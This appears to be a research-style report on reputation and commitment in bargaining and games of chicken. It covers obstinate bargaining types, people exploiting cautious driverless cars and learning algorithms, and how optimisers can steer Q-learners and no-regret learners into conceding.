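Obstinate types may differ in what they demand. A flexible player then chooses which type to imitate, and a demand becomes less credible as more flexible players adopt it. Suppose that a player is obstinate with probability 0.05 and that half of obstinate players demand 0.7. If every flexible player also demanded 0.7, someone making that demand would be obstinate with probability 0.026. If only a fifth of flexible players did, the probability would be 0.116. In equilibrium, flexible players spread themselves across demands so that each demand they use yields the same expected payoff.

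The greedier side becomes more likely to concede at the start as obstinate types become rarer. Suppose two equally patient players demand 0.6 and 0.7, and each is obstinate with probability z. Player 2, who demands 0.7, concedes at the start with probability 0.53 when z = 0.05 and 0.82 when z = 0.001, and this probability approaches one as z goes to zero. A player can protect itself by demanding one half. Against an equally patient opponent, it will be the less greedy side whenever the demands conflict, so the opponent will almost certainly concede at once if obstinate types are rare.

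With unequal discount rates r₁ and r₂, player 1's protected share is r₂/(r₁ + r₂). If player 2 is twice as impatient as player 1, player 1 gets two thirds. Abreu and Gul prove that payoffs approach these shares and delay disappears as obstinate types become very rare, provided that many kinds of them exist and neither player's chance of being obstinate vanishes much faster than the other's.

Rubinstein's model also predicts this split when players alternate offers at short, equal intervals. But in Abreu and Gul's model, unlike Rubinstein's, the exact procedure stops mattering once the players have announced their demands, as long as both can make offers frequently. Who announces a demand first can still matter.

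### The cost of being known to be flexible

Now suppose player 1 is obstinate with probability 0.05 but player 2's reputation is weaker. With the original demands, player 2 concedes at the start with probability 0.91 if its chance of being obstinate is 0.01, and with probability 0.99 if that chance is 0.001. If the chance is zero, its flexible types would never run out, so it concedes at once.

Roger Myerson had already obtained this one-sided result in his 1991 game theory textbook. The reasoning resembles Coase's argument about the seller who can't promise to stop cutting the price. Suppose the side known to be flexible plans to hold out until some date and then concede. A flexible opponent who is only imitating obstinacy won't give way shortly before that date, because the concession is so close. The first side therefore gains nothing from the last stretch of waiting and should concede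 a little earlier. The same reasoning rules out each earlier date in turn, so the plan to hold out fails.

When offers are almost continuous, this conclusion holds whatever the chance that the opponent is obstinate, even one in a thousand. If some time passes between offers, the weaker side may hold out briefly before giving in.

An agent in this position also faces higher demands. Since it will concede to any demand an obstinate player might make, its counterpart does best by imitating the greediest obstinate type. If that type insists on 0.9, the agent gets 0.1. Its exploitability relative to an equal split is 0.4, even though its counterpart may be willing to accept half.

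A software agent whose published instructions permit concessions can't pretend to be obstinate, while a counterpart whose instructions are secret can. If the published instructions instead told the agent never to accept less than half, it would be an obstinate type with a moderate demand, and a flexible counterpart that knew this would do best to accept that demand.

The conclusion also depends on the agent recognising that holding out is pointless and conceding as a result. An agent that holds out for a fixed time regardless will take longer to concede, but a counterpart that knows how long can still wait.

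The obstinate type must also refuse anything less than it demands. Abreu and Gul give an example, due to a referee, in which it doesn't. Suppose the obstinate version of player 1 demands 0.6 but would accept anything above 0.48, and two players known to be flexible would split the surplus about equally. Player 2 can then offer slightly more than 0.48. An obstinate player 1 accepts, while a flexible one refuses, which reveals that it is flexible, and gets about 0.5. Player 1 doesn't get 0.6 in either case, and the details of the bargaining procedure matter again.

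Outside options can remove the effect of a reputation for refusing to concede. A player with an alternative worth more than giving in need not accept an obstinate demand, so a buyer with a second supplier is much harder to press than one without. Ekmekci and Zhang (2024), in *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities*, cite a 2002 result by Compte and Jehiel that such options cancel the effects of reputation.

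Abreu and Gul's players also divide a surplus only once. In repeated games such as repeated chicken, two players who both turn out to be flexible can still punish each other in later rounds, so reputation does not generally lead to one predictable outcome.

### Do people imitate obstinate players?

In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested Abreu and Gul's model in laboratory experiments. They introduced obstinate types with particular demands, which gave the other participants a reason to copy those demands. Such imitation is hard to study with field data, because an observer usually can't tell a bargainer who cannot concede from one who is pretending.

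The participants copied the obstinate types, as the model predicts. Embrey and colleagues also found signs of what they call complementary types, players who opened by asking only for what an obstinate opponent's demand would leave them, such as 0.3 if the obstinate demand were 0.7. These players make imitation more attractive, because an imitator who meets one gets its full demand without having to hold out.

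The model predicted quantities less accurately. Participants made aggressive demands more often and stayed in conflict longer than the theory predicts. These findings may be connected, because higher demands slow concessions in the model. With a discount rate of 0.1, raising both players' demands from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers each player's concession rate from 0.2 to 0.033. The average wait for the first concession then rises from 2.5 units of time to 15, as long as flexible types remain.

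The experiment thus supports the claim that people will pretend to be obstinate when obstinate players exist, but gives much less support to using the formulas to forecast how long a dispute will last. Embrey and colleagues consider the model most useful where the process that produces obstinate play is well established. A bargainer who doesn't know which demands an obstinate player would make has nothing definite to imitate.

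### When stubborn players choose their demands

Abreu and Gul's obstinate types make no choices, but a political leader who can't retreat from a public promise may have chosen that promise carefully. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2025) uses the example of Theresa May's "red lines" in the Brexit negotiations, which she could not have abandoned without severe political damage. In its model, a stubborn player chooses its opening demand but can never concede afterwards. Both sides are equally patient and announce their demands at the same time.

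With this change, the model no longer gives a single prediction. In one equilibrium, each player is stubborn with probability 0.1, and both stubborn and flexible players demand either 1/3 or 4/5. Flexible players make the higher demand 62 per cent of the time and stubborn ones 77 per cent. When one player demands 4/5 and the other 1/3, the player who demanded 4/5 gives way at once with a probability of about 0.72. The expected payoff is 0.371 for a flexible player and 0.362 for a stubborn one, compared with the 0.5 that both would get by demanding one half.

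In another equilibrium, where each player is stubborn with probability 0.5, stubborn players demand 1/3 and flexible players demand 4/5. A flexible player who meets a stubborn one concedes immediately and receives 2/3, while two flexible players fight a war of attrition that leaves each with an expected payoff of 0.2. Delay is therefore a sign of flexibility. Stubborn players demand less because they lose more from a conflict, which they cannot end.

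When stubborn players are very rare, equilibria of these kinds can support any expected payoff between zero and one half for each player. When nearly everyone is stubborn, symmetric equilibria lead either to immediate agreement on an equal split or to delays so long that both sides get almost nothing. A high rate of stubbornness may be realistic. Sanktjohanser points to data from eBay's Best Offer platform, where a significant share of negotiations end without a deal after a delay, which is hard to explain if stubborn players are rare.

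The wide range of outcomes depends on how players interpret unexpected demands. In many of these equilibria, a player who demands more than expected makes the other side certain that it is flexible, and so gets no concession. If players must always allow some chance that an unexpected demand comes from a stubborn player, the only symmetric equilibrium in which flexible and stubborn players make the same demands is an equal split. Such equilibria also approach an equal split if a few players are bound to demand exactly half and all kinds of obstinacy become very rare.

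### Courts and arbitrators

A party to a dispute can often threaten to call in a court or an arbitrator. Ekmekci and Zhang add this option to Abreu and Gul's model. Some players have a justified claim, which a court would tend to uphold, and never accept less than they demand. The others have an unjustified claim and can concede or bluff. In the main version, only one player can issue an ultimatum, and the other must then give in or let the court or arbitrator decide. A justified challenger gets chances to issue an ultimatum at random times and always takes them, but an unjustified challenger can bluff at any moment.

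The right to go to court can expose a challenger's weak claim, because someone with a good case would have sued at the first opportunity. Every day without an ultimatum can then count as evidence against the challenger and slow the growth of its reputation. The effect reverses when unjustified players issue ultimatums more often than justified ones do, since silence then suggests a good case. Ekmekci and Zhang find that the option may benefit an unjustified challenger only if its initial reputation is neither very low nor very high.

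If justified claims are very rare and can take many different sizes, the challenger gets Abreu and Gul's share as long as chances to issue an ultimatum arrive at a rate below its discount rate. If they arrive faster, the arrival rate replaces the challenger's discount rate in the formula. Suppose both sides have a discount rate of 0.1. If chances arrive at a rate below 0.1, the challenger gets 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1), or one half. If they arrive at a rate of 0.3, it gets 0.1/(0.3 + 0.1), or one quarter, which is the share it would get in Abreu and Gul's model if it were three times as impatient.

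An agent that can use an arbitrator but doesn't may weaken itself. The other side can also commit in advance to contesting every ultimatum, which Ekmekci and Zhang compare to joining a defence alliance. This deters bluffs and can help a player with a weak reputation. But it also leads to open conflict with challengers whose claims are justified, and hurts a player whose reputation was already strong.

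### Finding out whether the other side is obstinate

In all these models, each side learns about the other only by watching it hold out. In repeated dealings, one side may be able to set a policy that leads the other to reveal this information. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) studies a leader who commits to a policy for several rounds and a follower whose preferences, or type, the leader doesn't know. The follower knows that its replies will affect how the leader treats it later.

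Albert and colleagues show that in games with randomly drawn payoffs, the probability that learning raises such a leader's average payoff approaches one as the number of possible follower types grows. In the worst case, a fixed policy can still be best. They also show that pricing is an unusual case. There, a well-known result is that if a patient buyer has a fixed but secret value for a good, no policy that changes the price in response to his purchases earns more than repeating the best single price every round, because, like Coase's buyers, he would hold out for the price cuts.

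Chicken shows both the difficulty and the possible gain. Suppose a leader plays two rounds, with the payoffs from the table at the start of the report, against a follower who has a 0.2 probability of being obstinate, meaning the follower never swerves. If the leader commits to going straight in both rounds, a flexible follower swerves twice. The leader gets 7 from a flexible follower and 2 from an obstinate one, or 6 on average.

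Suppose the leader tries to avoid the second crash by promising to swerve in round 2 if the follower goes straight in round 1. A flexible follower gets 3 in total if it yields twice, but 4.5 if it goes straight twice (1 in round 1 and 3.5 in round 2), so it imitates the obstinate type. The leader therefore learns nothing about the follower's type and ends up with 2.5 against every follower.

A smaller concession works. If the leader swerves in round 2 with a probability just below 1/3 after a crash, a flexible follower who pretends to be obstinate gets 1 in round 1 and slightly less than 2 in round 2. It does better by yielding from the start, so a crash now reliably identifies the obstinate type. Learning the follower's type raises the leader's average payoff only slightly, to about 6.03, because any larger concession to obstinate followers would lead flexible ones to imitate them.

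Even this gain requires the leader to keep its word. After a crash in round 1, the leader knows that the follower is obstinate, so the leader would rather swerve for certain, which gives it 1.5 instead of 1. A flexible follower who expects the leader to do this will crash in round 1 too.

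## How people treat machines that yield or adapt

Participants in Embrey and colleagues' bargaining experiment pretended to be obstinate to win concessions from one another. People may put more pressure on a machine than on a person, because the machine gives way to everyone by the same rule and can't resent doing so. Driverless cars are the most visible example. Their makers program them to stop rather than risk hitting anyone, and people nearby soon notice that they do.

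### Chicken at the crosswalk

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used game theory to predict how pedestrians would respond to self-driving cars. He treated a crossing as a game of chicken between a car and a pedestrian who both want to go first. According to UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*, the pedestrian in his model gave way to a human driver but crossed in front of a self-driving car, which waited.

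Pedestrians have far more to lose in a collision than drivers, so most yield to human drivers even when they have the right of way. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a short account of the work written for planners, Millard-Ball (2016) explains that pedestrians can't rule out a drunk or distracted driver. They can rule this out with a driverless car, so they cross safely whenever the car has enough room to see them and brake.

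A very small difference in reliability can change who yields. With Littman and Stone's payoffs for chicken, but with a crash worth −1,000 to the pedestrian, going first is better only if the car yields with a probability above 0.9995. The pedestrian should wait if human drivers fail to stop once in 1,000 encounters, but cross if driverless cars fail once in 10,000. Human drivers thus get some of their priority from their carelessness, which makes a collision a credible danger. Schelling's driver creates the same danger on purpose by throwing away the steering wheel.

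Local custom also affects who yields. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* points out that crossing is riskier where pedestrians normally wait, which gives them more reason to wait. A town can therefore settle on either equilibrium in chicken, the one where the car goes first or the one where the pedestrian does. If cars always stop for people, only the second remains.

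Millard-Ball outlined three possible results. Pedestrians might cross city streets at will and slow traffic so much that most people would get around the centre on foot. Cities might put up fences, fine jaywalkers and hold them liable for accidents, which would make it harder or riskier to exploit the cars' policy of yielding without changing the policy itself. Or people might keep driving themselves because human drivers would get through faster. He also thought driverless cars might exploit one another by cutting in, since the other car would be sure to brake. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* repeats his example of a Honda that cuts off a Toyota but not another Honda.

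The prediction depends on pedestrians knowing which cars are driverless. If manufacturers leave them unmarked, as Volvo planned to do in a pilot programme, people may hesitate to step out.

### Driverless taxis in traffic

Millard-Ball set his scenario in 2050, in cities where nearly every car drives itself. Companies such as Waymo already run driverless taxis among human drivers, and the best measurements so far are of how those drivers behave. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) summarises a field experiment by Soni and colleagues, in which participants accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when they met a driverless car. Soni and colleagues attributed this to people exploiting the car's defensive driving. Wen and colleagues, using Waymo's driving records, and Rahmati and colleagues also found that people follow driverless cars more closely.

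Pulling into a small gap in front of a driverless car is stronger evidence of exploitation than following one closely, because it forces the car to brake. A driver who follows closely gets no concession and may simply expect the car to drive steadily.

One passenger interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said that the taxi didn't dare to compete for lanes, while "other cars dare to cut in front of it". Another said that the taxi kept braking hard in Wuhan when other cars overtook or changed lanes, but added that drivers there won't necessarily yield to anyone, so ordinary local driving may partly explain the braking.

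Most of the evidence on pedestrians comes from surveys about what they would do. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of how pedestrians respond to convoys of automated trucks, lists two of these surveys. Zhao and colleagues (2022) surveyed 493 people in Australia, who were more willing to make a risky crossing in front of a driverless car than in front of a human-driven one and thought it less dangerous. Feng and colleagues (2024) showed videos to 589 people in China and found that those who trusted driverless cars more were more willing to cross. Both results fit Millard-Ball's explanation, but people may be more willing to take risks in a questionnaire than on a real street.

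A few people have exploited the rule in a way his model leaves out. *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (Griffith, March 2026) describes how a man in San Francisco stood by a Waymo taxi with three passengers inside, punched its windows and threatened to kill them. The car stayed still while he was close, and Waymo told the passengers that it would not direct the car away with someone nearby. The attack lasted about six minutes, until he moved far enough away for the car to leave. Griffith notes that a taxi driver would have driven away. Waymo called the incident rare.

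Waymo seems to have made its cars yield less readily. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) reports that they drive more assertively than they did four years earlier but remain very cautious when pedestrians are near a crosswalk. The evidence therefore supports part of the prediction, since some drivers do push driverless cars to yield and pedestrians say that they would. It does not show the gridlock that Millard-Ball predicted, but he expected that only once such cars were the norm.

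### Punishing bullies on a one-lane bridge

*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes an online game used to compare a self-driving car that always yields with one that retaliates. In each of 20 rounds, a participant's car and the self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that started closer had the right of way, and each side had it equally often. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus 1 cent for every two seconds they took to reach the other side.

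Eighteen people faced a cautious car that backed off the bridge if they drove onto it. Cooper and colleagues counted it as bullying when a participant made the car back off despite its right of way, or blocked it until the round ended. The other 37 people faced a car that drove just as cautiously until the participant bullied it. It then punished the participant in the next round and resumed cooperating once they respected the right of way. Littman also helped design this experiment, and the car's switching between cooperation and punishment follows the same tit-for-tat principle as his Godfather program.

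The harshest punishment would be to block the bridge indefinitely, but then the self-driving car wouldn't get across either. Cooper and colleagues looked for the strategy that earns the car the most while holding the driver's reward to a cap, on the assumption that the driver best responds. They call this a Stackelberg punishment. If the car follows policy a, and M(a) is the driver's best response to it, the car chooses a to

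maximise V_car(a, M(a)), subject to V_driver(a, M(a)) ≤ θ,

where V is each side's expected reward and θ is the cap. With no cap, the answer is the ordinary Stackelberg strategy, which in this game is to take the bridge first every time, whoever has the right of way.

To compute the punishment, they reduced the game to four positions for each car and ten decisions for each side, which still gave a tree of about 2.6 million points. Their algorithm works backward from the possible endings. At each point, it records the most the car can earn for each reward the driver might end up with, including rewards the car can produce by choosing at random between two moves. Where the driver moves next, it keeps only outcomes he would accept if the car responded to any other choice by punishing him as severely as it could. At the start of the tree, it picks the best outcome for the car among those that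 leave the driver with no more than θ.

The payoffs in this simplified game show why the car needed a low cap. A driver gets 12 cents by crossing first and 10 by waiting for a car that crosses quickly. If the punishing car only took the next turn, a bully would lose at most the 2 cents he had gained. Cooper and colleagues set the cap at 2 cents. The car then drove onto the bridge and held the driver up for 18 seconds before it finished crossing. Bullying still gained 2 cents but cost 8 to 10 in the following round, except in the last round, when no punishment could follow.

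About 15 per cent of participants never bullied the car. Cooper and colleagues excluded them from the comparison because both cars behaved identically until they were bullied.

| | Cautious car | Punishing car |
|---|---|---|
| **Bullied once only** | 0 | 14 |
| **Bullied more than once** | 16 | 17 |

If the type of car made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.0016 (Fisher's exact test). More than half of those the car punished tried again, though most gave up after a few rounds.

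Only 32 per cent of the group that faced the cautious car called their own driving fair, while 91 per cent called the car's driving fair. One participant wrote that they had simply pursued self-interest because the car was "completely submissive". In the group with the punishing car, 73 per cent called their own driving fair. Retaliation made the car seem only slightly less fair, with 85 per cent of that group calling its driving fair.

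The result comes from a small online sample of Americans who played for cents and faced no physical danger. The punishing car also sounded its horn while someone bullied it and throughout the round of punishment, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the horn from that of the delay. Cooper and colleagues had noticed that, without the horn, participants didn't understand why the car was reacting. Comments after the experiment suggest that the delay mattered more. One participant saw after a single punishment that they lost more in the next round than they had gained by bullying.

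### A market game against five learning algorithms

The cautious car followed a fixed rule, but people can also press a machine that adapts to them. In *Rage Against the Machines*, a working paper later published in a journal, Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008) had more than 600 people play a market game against learning algorithms. Most played over the internet for a place on a high-score list, and fifty played for money in a laboratory in Bonn. All knew that their opponent was a computer with a fixed algorithm, but not which one.

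For 40 rounds, each side chose how many units of a product to make. The price was 109 minus the total number of units, and each unit cost 1 to make. A side that made q units while the other made r earned (108 − q − r)q, as long as the price stayed above zero. The best response to r is (108 − r)/2, so a computer that best responds makes one unit fewer for every two its opponent adds. In equilibrium, each side makes 36 and earns 1,296. If one side commits to 54, the other does best to make 27, and they earn 1,458 and 729.

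The game resembles chicken, and choosing a large quantity is like driving straight. The table below applies the profit formula to quantities of 27, which is half the output that would maximise joint profit, and 48, which is roughly the average that people chose.

| | Computer makes 27 | Computer makes 48 |
|---|---|---|
| **Person makes 27** | 1,458, 1,458 | 891, 1,584 |
| **Person makes 48** | 1,584, 891 | 576, 576 |

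Each side earns the most by making 48 while the other makes 27, and both do worst when both make 48. Unlike drivers in a game of chicken, the players can also choose any amount in between, so a person can increase the pressure gradually.

The five algorithms used different information. The averages below come from internet players who could see the full history of the game.

| Algorithm | How it chooses | Person's average | Computer's average |
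|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | Best reply to the person's last quantity | 52.0 | 27.8 |
| Fictitious play | Best reply to the record of all the person's past quantities | 46.1 | 31.9 |
| Trial and error | Moves by 4 units and reverses direction if profit falls | 49.0 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Favours quantities near those that have earned most | 47.5 | 35.7 |
| Imitation | Copies whichever side's quantity earned more last round | 46.4 | 48.4 |

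Pilot participants had guessed the algorithms' rules too easily, so Dürsch and colleagues added random noise to every algorithm except reinforcement learning, which is already random. People still earned substantially more than every algorithm except imitation.

Players who beat the computer, however, did not always earn more than the equilibrium profit of 1,296. First-time players averaged slightly less than that against best response, fictitious play, and trial and error. Many had reduced their opponent's profit without raising their own. Those who played again did better, and against best response and fictitious play they averaged more than the equilibrium profit.

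The simplest successful tactic was to make about 54 units in every round and wait for the computer to cut back. One player found a better one against the best-response algorithm by repeating the quantities 108, 70, 54 and 42. Making 108 units loses 108, but the computer responds by making nothing in the next round, when the player makes 70 and earns 2,660. Because the computer responds to each quantity one round late, the player then earns 1,890 from making 54 and 1,638 from making 42 before returning to 108. The cycle averages 1,520 a round, more than steady commitment can earn. The best possible cycle of whole numbers averages only 2 more.

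People could earn the largest profits against the reinforcement learning algorithm, but this depended on luck, because the algorithm's early random choices only sometimes left it stuck at a very low output. The top player faced a computer stuck this way, chose roughly the most profitable quantity in response and averaged 2,117 a round. On average, though, people earned less than the equilibrium profit against this algorithm.

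An imitator resists pressure because it compares its profit with its rival's and copies whichever side earned more. Both sides sell at the same price, so whenever the price is above cost, the side that sells more earns more. Suppose the person makes 54 units and the imitator 36. They earn 972 and 648, so the imitator switches to 54, and if the person stays at 54 too, both earn nothing. If the person retreats to 27, the imitator earns 1,458 to the person's 729 and has no reason to change. An imitator therefore raises its output to match a more aggressive rival and never lowers it when the rival retreats.

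Even the most successful players earned less than the equilibrium profit against the imitation algorithm, although a programming error made it slightly less aggressive than Dürsch and colleagues intended. Imitation was the only algorithm that earned more than its human opponents. But both sides' profits declined over the 40 rounds, and first-time players earned less than half as much against it as against best response, fictitious play, or trial and error. Imitation is hard to exploit for much the same reason as a driver who never swerves, and the result is similarly bad for both sides.

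### What holds people back

People first have to discover that a machine will yield. On the bridge, this usually took a few rounds. In the market game, players gained an edge over the best-response algorithm almost immediately, because it reacted only to their last move. Fictitious play gives old moves as much weight as new ones, so players had to keep their output high for much longer before the algorithm yielded, and their profits rose only gradually.

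Practice helped people exploit a computer when its rule was easy to work out. Dürsch and colleagues counted how many players made at least 50 units in 36 or more of the 40 rounds. Against best response, the share was 19 per cent among first-time players and 32 per cent among returning players. Against fictitious play, it was 13 per cent and 11 per cent. An agent that learns slowly can therefore delay exploitation, though a patient opponent still has reason to keep trying.

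Fairness appears to restrain people less when they play against a machine. Dürsch and colleagues compared their results with those of an earlier, similar experiment in which people played each other. People chose quantities averaging about 9 per cent below the equilibrium against each other, and more than 33 per cent above it against computers. Among those who played computers in the laboratory for money, the average was still more than 17 per cent above. They suggest that people may care about treating another person fairly, may expect a person to retaliate, or may think a person is harder to fool.

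The comparison can't separate these reasons, and it may exaggerate them. Four of the five algorithms did tend to cut back under pressure, while a human opponent might not have, so players had a better reason to be aggressive toward computers. Pay also affected output. In the laboratory, average output was 42.3 when pay depended on profit, 47.7 when participants received a fixed fee, and 48.5 when they received nothing. The last two figures are close to the internet average of 48.7, so the setting made little difference.

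Fear of retaliation had the clearest effect in the bridge experiment, where the same two cars met 20 times and punishment came in the next round. A taxi on a public road may never meet the same driver again. To punish him as Cooper and colleagues' car did, the taxi's operator would have to recognise him in a later encounter and deliberately hold him up, along with everyone behind him. The fines and fences in Millard-Ball's second scenario don't require a later encounter, so they deter even a pedestrian who will meet the car only once.

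## Learning algorithms as predictable conceders

An agent can be easy to pressure into conceding even if nobody programmed it to concede. Littman and Stone's Q-learners swerved because the Bully strategy never did, and some of the algorithms in Dürsch and colleagues' market game gave way to people for the same reason. These programs are naive learners, which treat the other player as a fixed part of the environment.

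### How a Q-learner comes to swerve

Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, use a simple form of Q-learning with one estimate, Q, for each action. After it plays action a and receives payoff r, it changes only the estimate for that action:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each new payoff moves the estimate. At α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way toward the latest payoff.

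Suppose a learner with α = 0.1 plays chicken, with Littman and Stone's payoffs, against an opponent that always goes straight. The learner always picks the action with the higher estimated payoff. It starts with estimates of 3 for swerving and 3.5 for going straight, which would be correct against an opponent that always swerved.

The learner goes straight too, crashes and receives 1, so its estimate for going straight drops from 3.5 to 3.25. Two more crashes lower it to 2.82. Swerving now has the higher estimate, 3, so the learner swerves and receives 1.5, which lowers that estimate too. It then switches back and forth as both estimates fall. But the estimate for swerving can't fall below 1.5, while each crash brings the estimate for going straight closer to 1. After the sixteenth crash, in round 60, the estimate for going straight is 1.46, and the learner swerves from then on.

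Teaching this lesson lowers the counterpart's payoff at first. The counterpart earns 170 points in the first 60 rounds, compared with 180 if both drivers had swerved throughout. After that it earns half a point more per round than it would from mutual swerving, so it breaks even in round 80. Pressing a learner therefore makes sense only if the two will meet often enough to make up the early loss.

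The learner's final estimates are correct for the opponent it faced. They don't cover what a different opponent might have done if the learner had kept going straight, and its update rule would let it learn this only by trying.

### Bully, Godfather and slow learning

Littman and Stone gave an early demonstration of this in 2001, using two Q-learners. One had no memory, while the other kept separate estimates for rounds after it had swerved and rounds after it had tried to go straight. Both gave weight to future payoffs and chose at random a tenth of the time.

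The experiments matched these learners with each other, with Bully, which never swerves, and with Godfather, which copies its counterpart's last move. In other games, Godfather follows a more general rule of looking for a pair of actions that gives both players more than their security levels. If its counterpart departs from that pair, Godfather holds it to its security level for a round.

| Program | Average against memoryless learner | Average against learner with memory |
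|---|---|---|
| **Memoryless learner** | 2.452 | 2.391 |
| **Learner with memory** | 2.535 | 2.868 |
| **Bully** | 3.375 | 3.374 |
| **Godfather** | 2.849 | 2.948 |

Two memoryless learners usually end up in one of the two unequal equilibria, and chance decides which of them swerves. With their random moves included, the driver who mostly goes straight should average 3.35 and the other 1.55, for a mean of 2.45, which agrees with the result. The standard deviation across matches was 0.70 for this pair but only 0.007 for Bully against the same learner. A naive learner therefore has a roughly even chance of getting the higher payoff against another naive learner, but almost no chance against Bully.

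Godfather did best with the learner that remembered its last move. That learner could learn that swerving leads to a good next round and going straight leads to a bad one. The memoryless learner can't connect a punishment with the move that caused it, but it also mostly cooperated with Godfather, which surprised Littman and Stone. They tentatively suggested that it swerved for a while, tried going straight, did well at first, and then returned to swerving once the punishments had lowered its estimate of the value of going straight. The cycle repeated every few dozen rounds. Two learners with memory also cooperated most of the time, apparently for similar reasons.

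Littman and Stone noted that two clever players would each want to be the slower learner, and comparing step sizes shows why. If one learner has a step size of 0.1 and the other 0.01, with the same starting estimates as before, then after three crashes the fast learner's estimate for going straight is 2.82, while the slow learner's is still 3.43. The fast learner tries swerving, and the slow one receives 3.5 for going straight. Even sixteen crashes in a row would leave the slow learner's estimate at 3.13, above the 3 it expects from swerving. It never swerves, and the fast learner ends up yielding permanently.

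Both designers have the same reason to make their programs learn more slowly, but both do worse if they both act on it. Two learners with a step size of 0.1 crash three times before they try anything else, while two with a step size of 0.01 crash 23 times. If neither program learns at all, the match is Bully against Bully, and each gets 1 in every round. Two Godfathers would get 3 each, so Littman and Stone suggest that Godfather may be the safer choice even though Bully earned more in their tests.

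The learner's estimates are private, but Arslantas and colleagues point out that an opponent can recompute them exactly if it knows the learning rule, the starting values, the step size and the payoffs, and sees every move. Instead of repeating one move, the opponent can then plan a sequence of moves that leads the estimates where it wants them.

In chicken, a patient opponent gains little from this, because going straight already earns it close to 3.5, the highest payoff in the table. This matters more in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Littman and Stone suggested that an opponent might teach a memoryless learner to cooperate there, exploit it for several rounds and then teach it again.

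### Simulated people in a deadlier game

The crash in Littman and Stone's table is mild. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, simulated a version with a harsher crash. Each driver gets 0 if both swerve and -10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets -1 and the other gets 1. Going straight then makes sense only if the other driver swerves with a probability above 0.9.

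Waldner and colleagues wanted to compare ordinary Q-learners with learners that have human-like preferences, and used no human participants. The human-like programs followed prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge risks. They measured each payoff against a reference point, gave losses about 2.25 times the weight of equal gains, and exaggerated small probabilities. For a single game of chicken with a reference point of zero, these formulas imply that a human-like driver should go straight only if it is about 98 per cent sure that the other driver will swerve.

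In the simulations, the human-like learner did not consistently give way to the ordinary one, although one might expect it to. When neither learner had a memory, the human-like one did better under two of the three methods of setting its reference point. When both could remember the last two rounds, they often mixed swerving with going straight, and neither had a clear advantage.

A third program had a larger effect than the difference in preferences. It chose its move from the payoff table on the assumption that its counterpart would best respond, so it always went straight. Waldner and colleagues call it an "aware human", but it is in effect Bully with prospect-theory preferences. Both kinds of learner yielded to it. Against a copy of itself, it crashed and lost 10 every round.

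These are tests of a model of people, and Waldner and colleagues do not offer them as predictions of human behaviour. The real participants in Dürsch and colleagues' experiment often noticed that the computer would back down and deliberately exploited this, which neither human-like learner could do.

### What a no-regret learner concedes

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved that a broad class of learning algorithms yields to pressure, so replacing Q-learning with a better algorithm may not solve the problem. They call the learner's counterpart the optimiser because it plans its moves with the learner's behaviour in mind.

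A learner's regret after T rounds is the most it could have earned by repeating one action against its counterpart's actual moves, minus what it did earn. A no-regret learner's regret per round shrinks to zero as T grows, whatever the counterpart does.

In chicken, this guarantee is enough to make the learner swerve. Suppose the optimiser goes straight in all T rounds. Swerving every time would have earned the learner 1.5T. Each time it goes straight instead, it loses half a point, so if it does this k times, its regret is 0.5k. A no-regret learner must therefore keep k small compared with T. The optimiser earns 3.5 in the other rounds, for a total of

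3.5(T − k) + k = 3.5T − 2.5k.

A learner whose regret is 100 after 10,000 rounds has gone straight 200 times, and the optimiser has averaged 3.45. Over a longer match, the optimiser's average approaches 3.5. The optimiser doesn't need to know which no-regret algorithm the learner uses.

Deng and colleagues' theorem extends this to any two-player game with a finite number of actions. Over a long enough match, the optimiser can secure an average payoff as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value, V. It does this by playing a slightly adjusted version of its best commitment every round. The best commitment often leaves the learner indifferent between two responses, and the learner might then choose the one that is worse for the optimiser. The optimiser therefore gives up a little of its payoff to make the response it wants strictly better for the learner. This works as long as the learner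 has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some combination of its other actions can always match or beat.

The guarantee gives the learner so little protection because regret compares the learner's earnings with what a fixed action would have earned against the same moves by the counterpart. It does not account for whether a tougher learner would have persuaded the counterpart to swerve. In chicken, the guarantee assures the learner of an average payoff that approaches at least 1.5, its security level, and the optimiser can hold the learner to exactly that.

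### When the optimiser can get more

Some no-regret learners concede even more than the Stackelberg value. These are the algorithms that Deng and colleagues call mean-based, which nearly always play whichever action would have earned the most so far. Many popular algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which shifts probability toward actions with better past results.

The table below adapts their example, using 0.1 in place of a number that shrinks as the match gets longer. The optimiser chooses the row and receives the first payoff in each cell.

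| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser gains only if it plays Bottom while the learner plays Right. A learner that knows the optimiser's mixture will play Right only if the optimiser plays Bottom at most half the time. The optimiser's payoffs of 2 and −2 then average at most zero, so its Stackelberg value is 0.

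Suppose the optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500. In the first half, the learner settles on Left, which reaches a total of 50, while Middle falls to −500 and Right stays at 0. Once the optimiser switches to Bottom, Left loses 1 a round and drops below Right after 50 rounds. Middle would now be the best choice, but its total stays below zero until the last round. The learner therefore plays Right for 450 rounds, and the optimiser averages 0.9 a round over the match.

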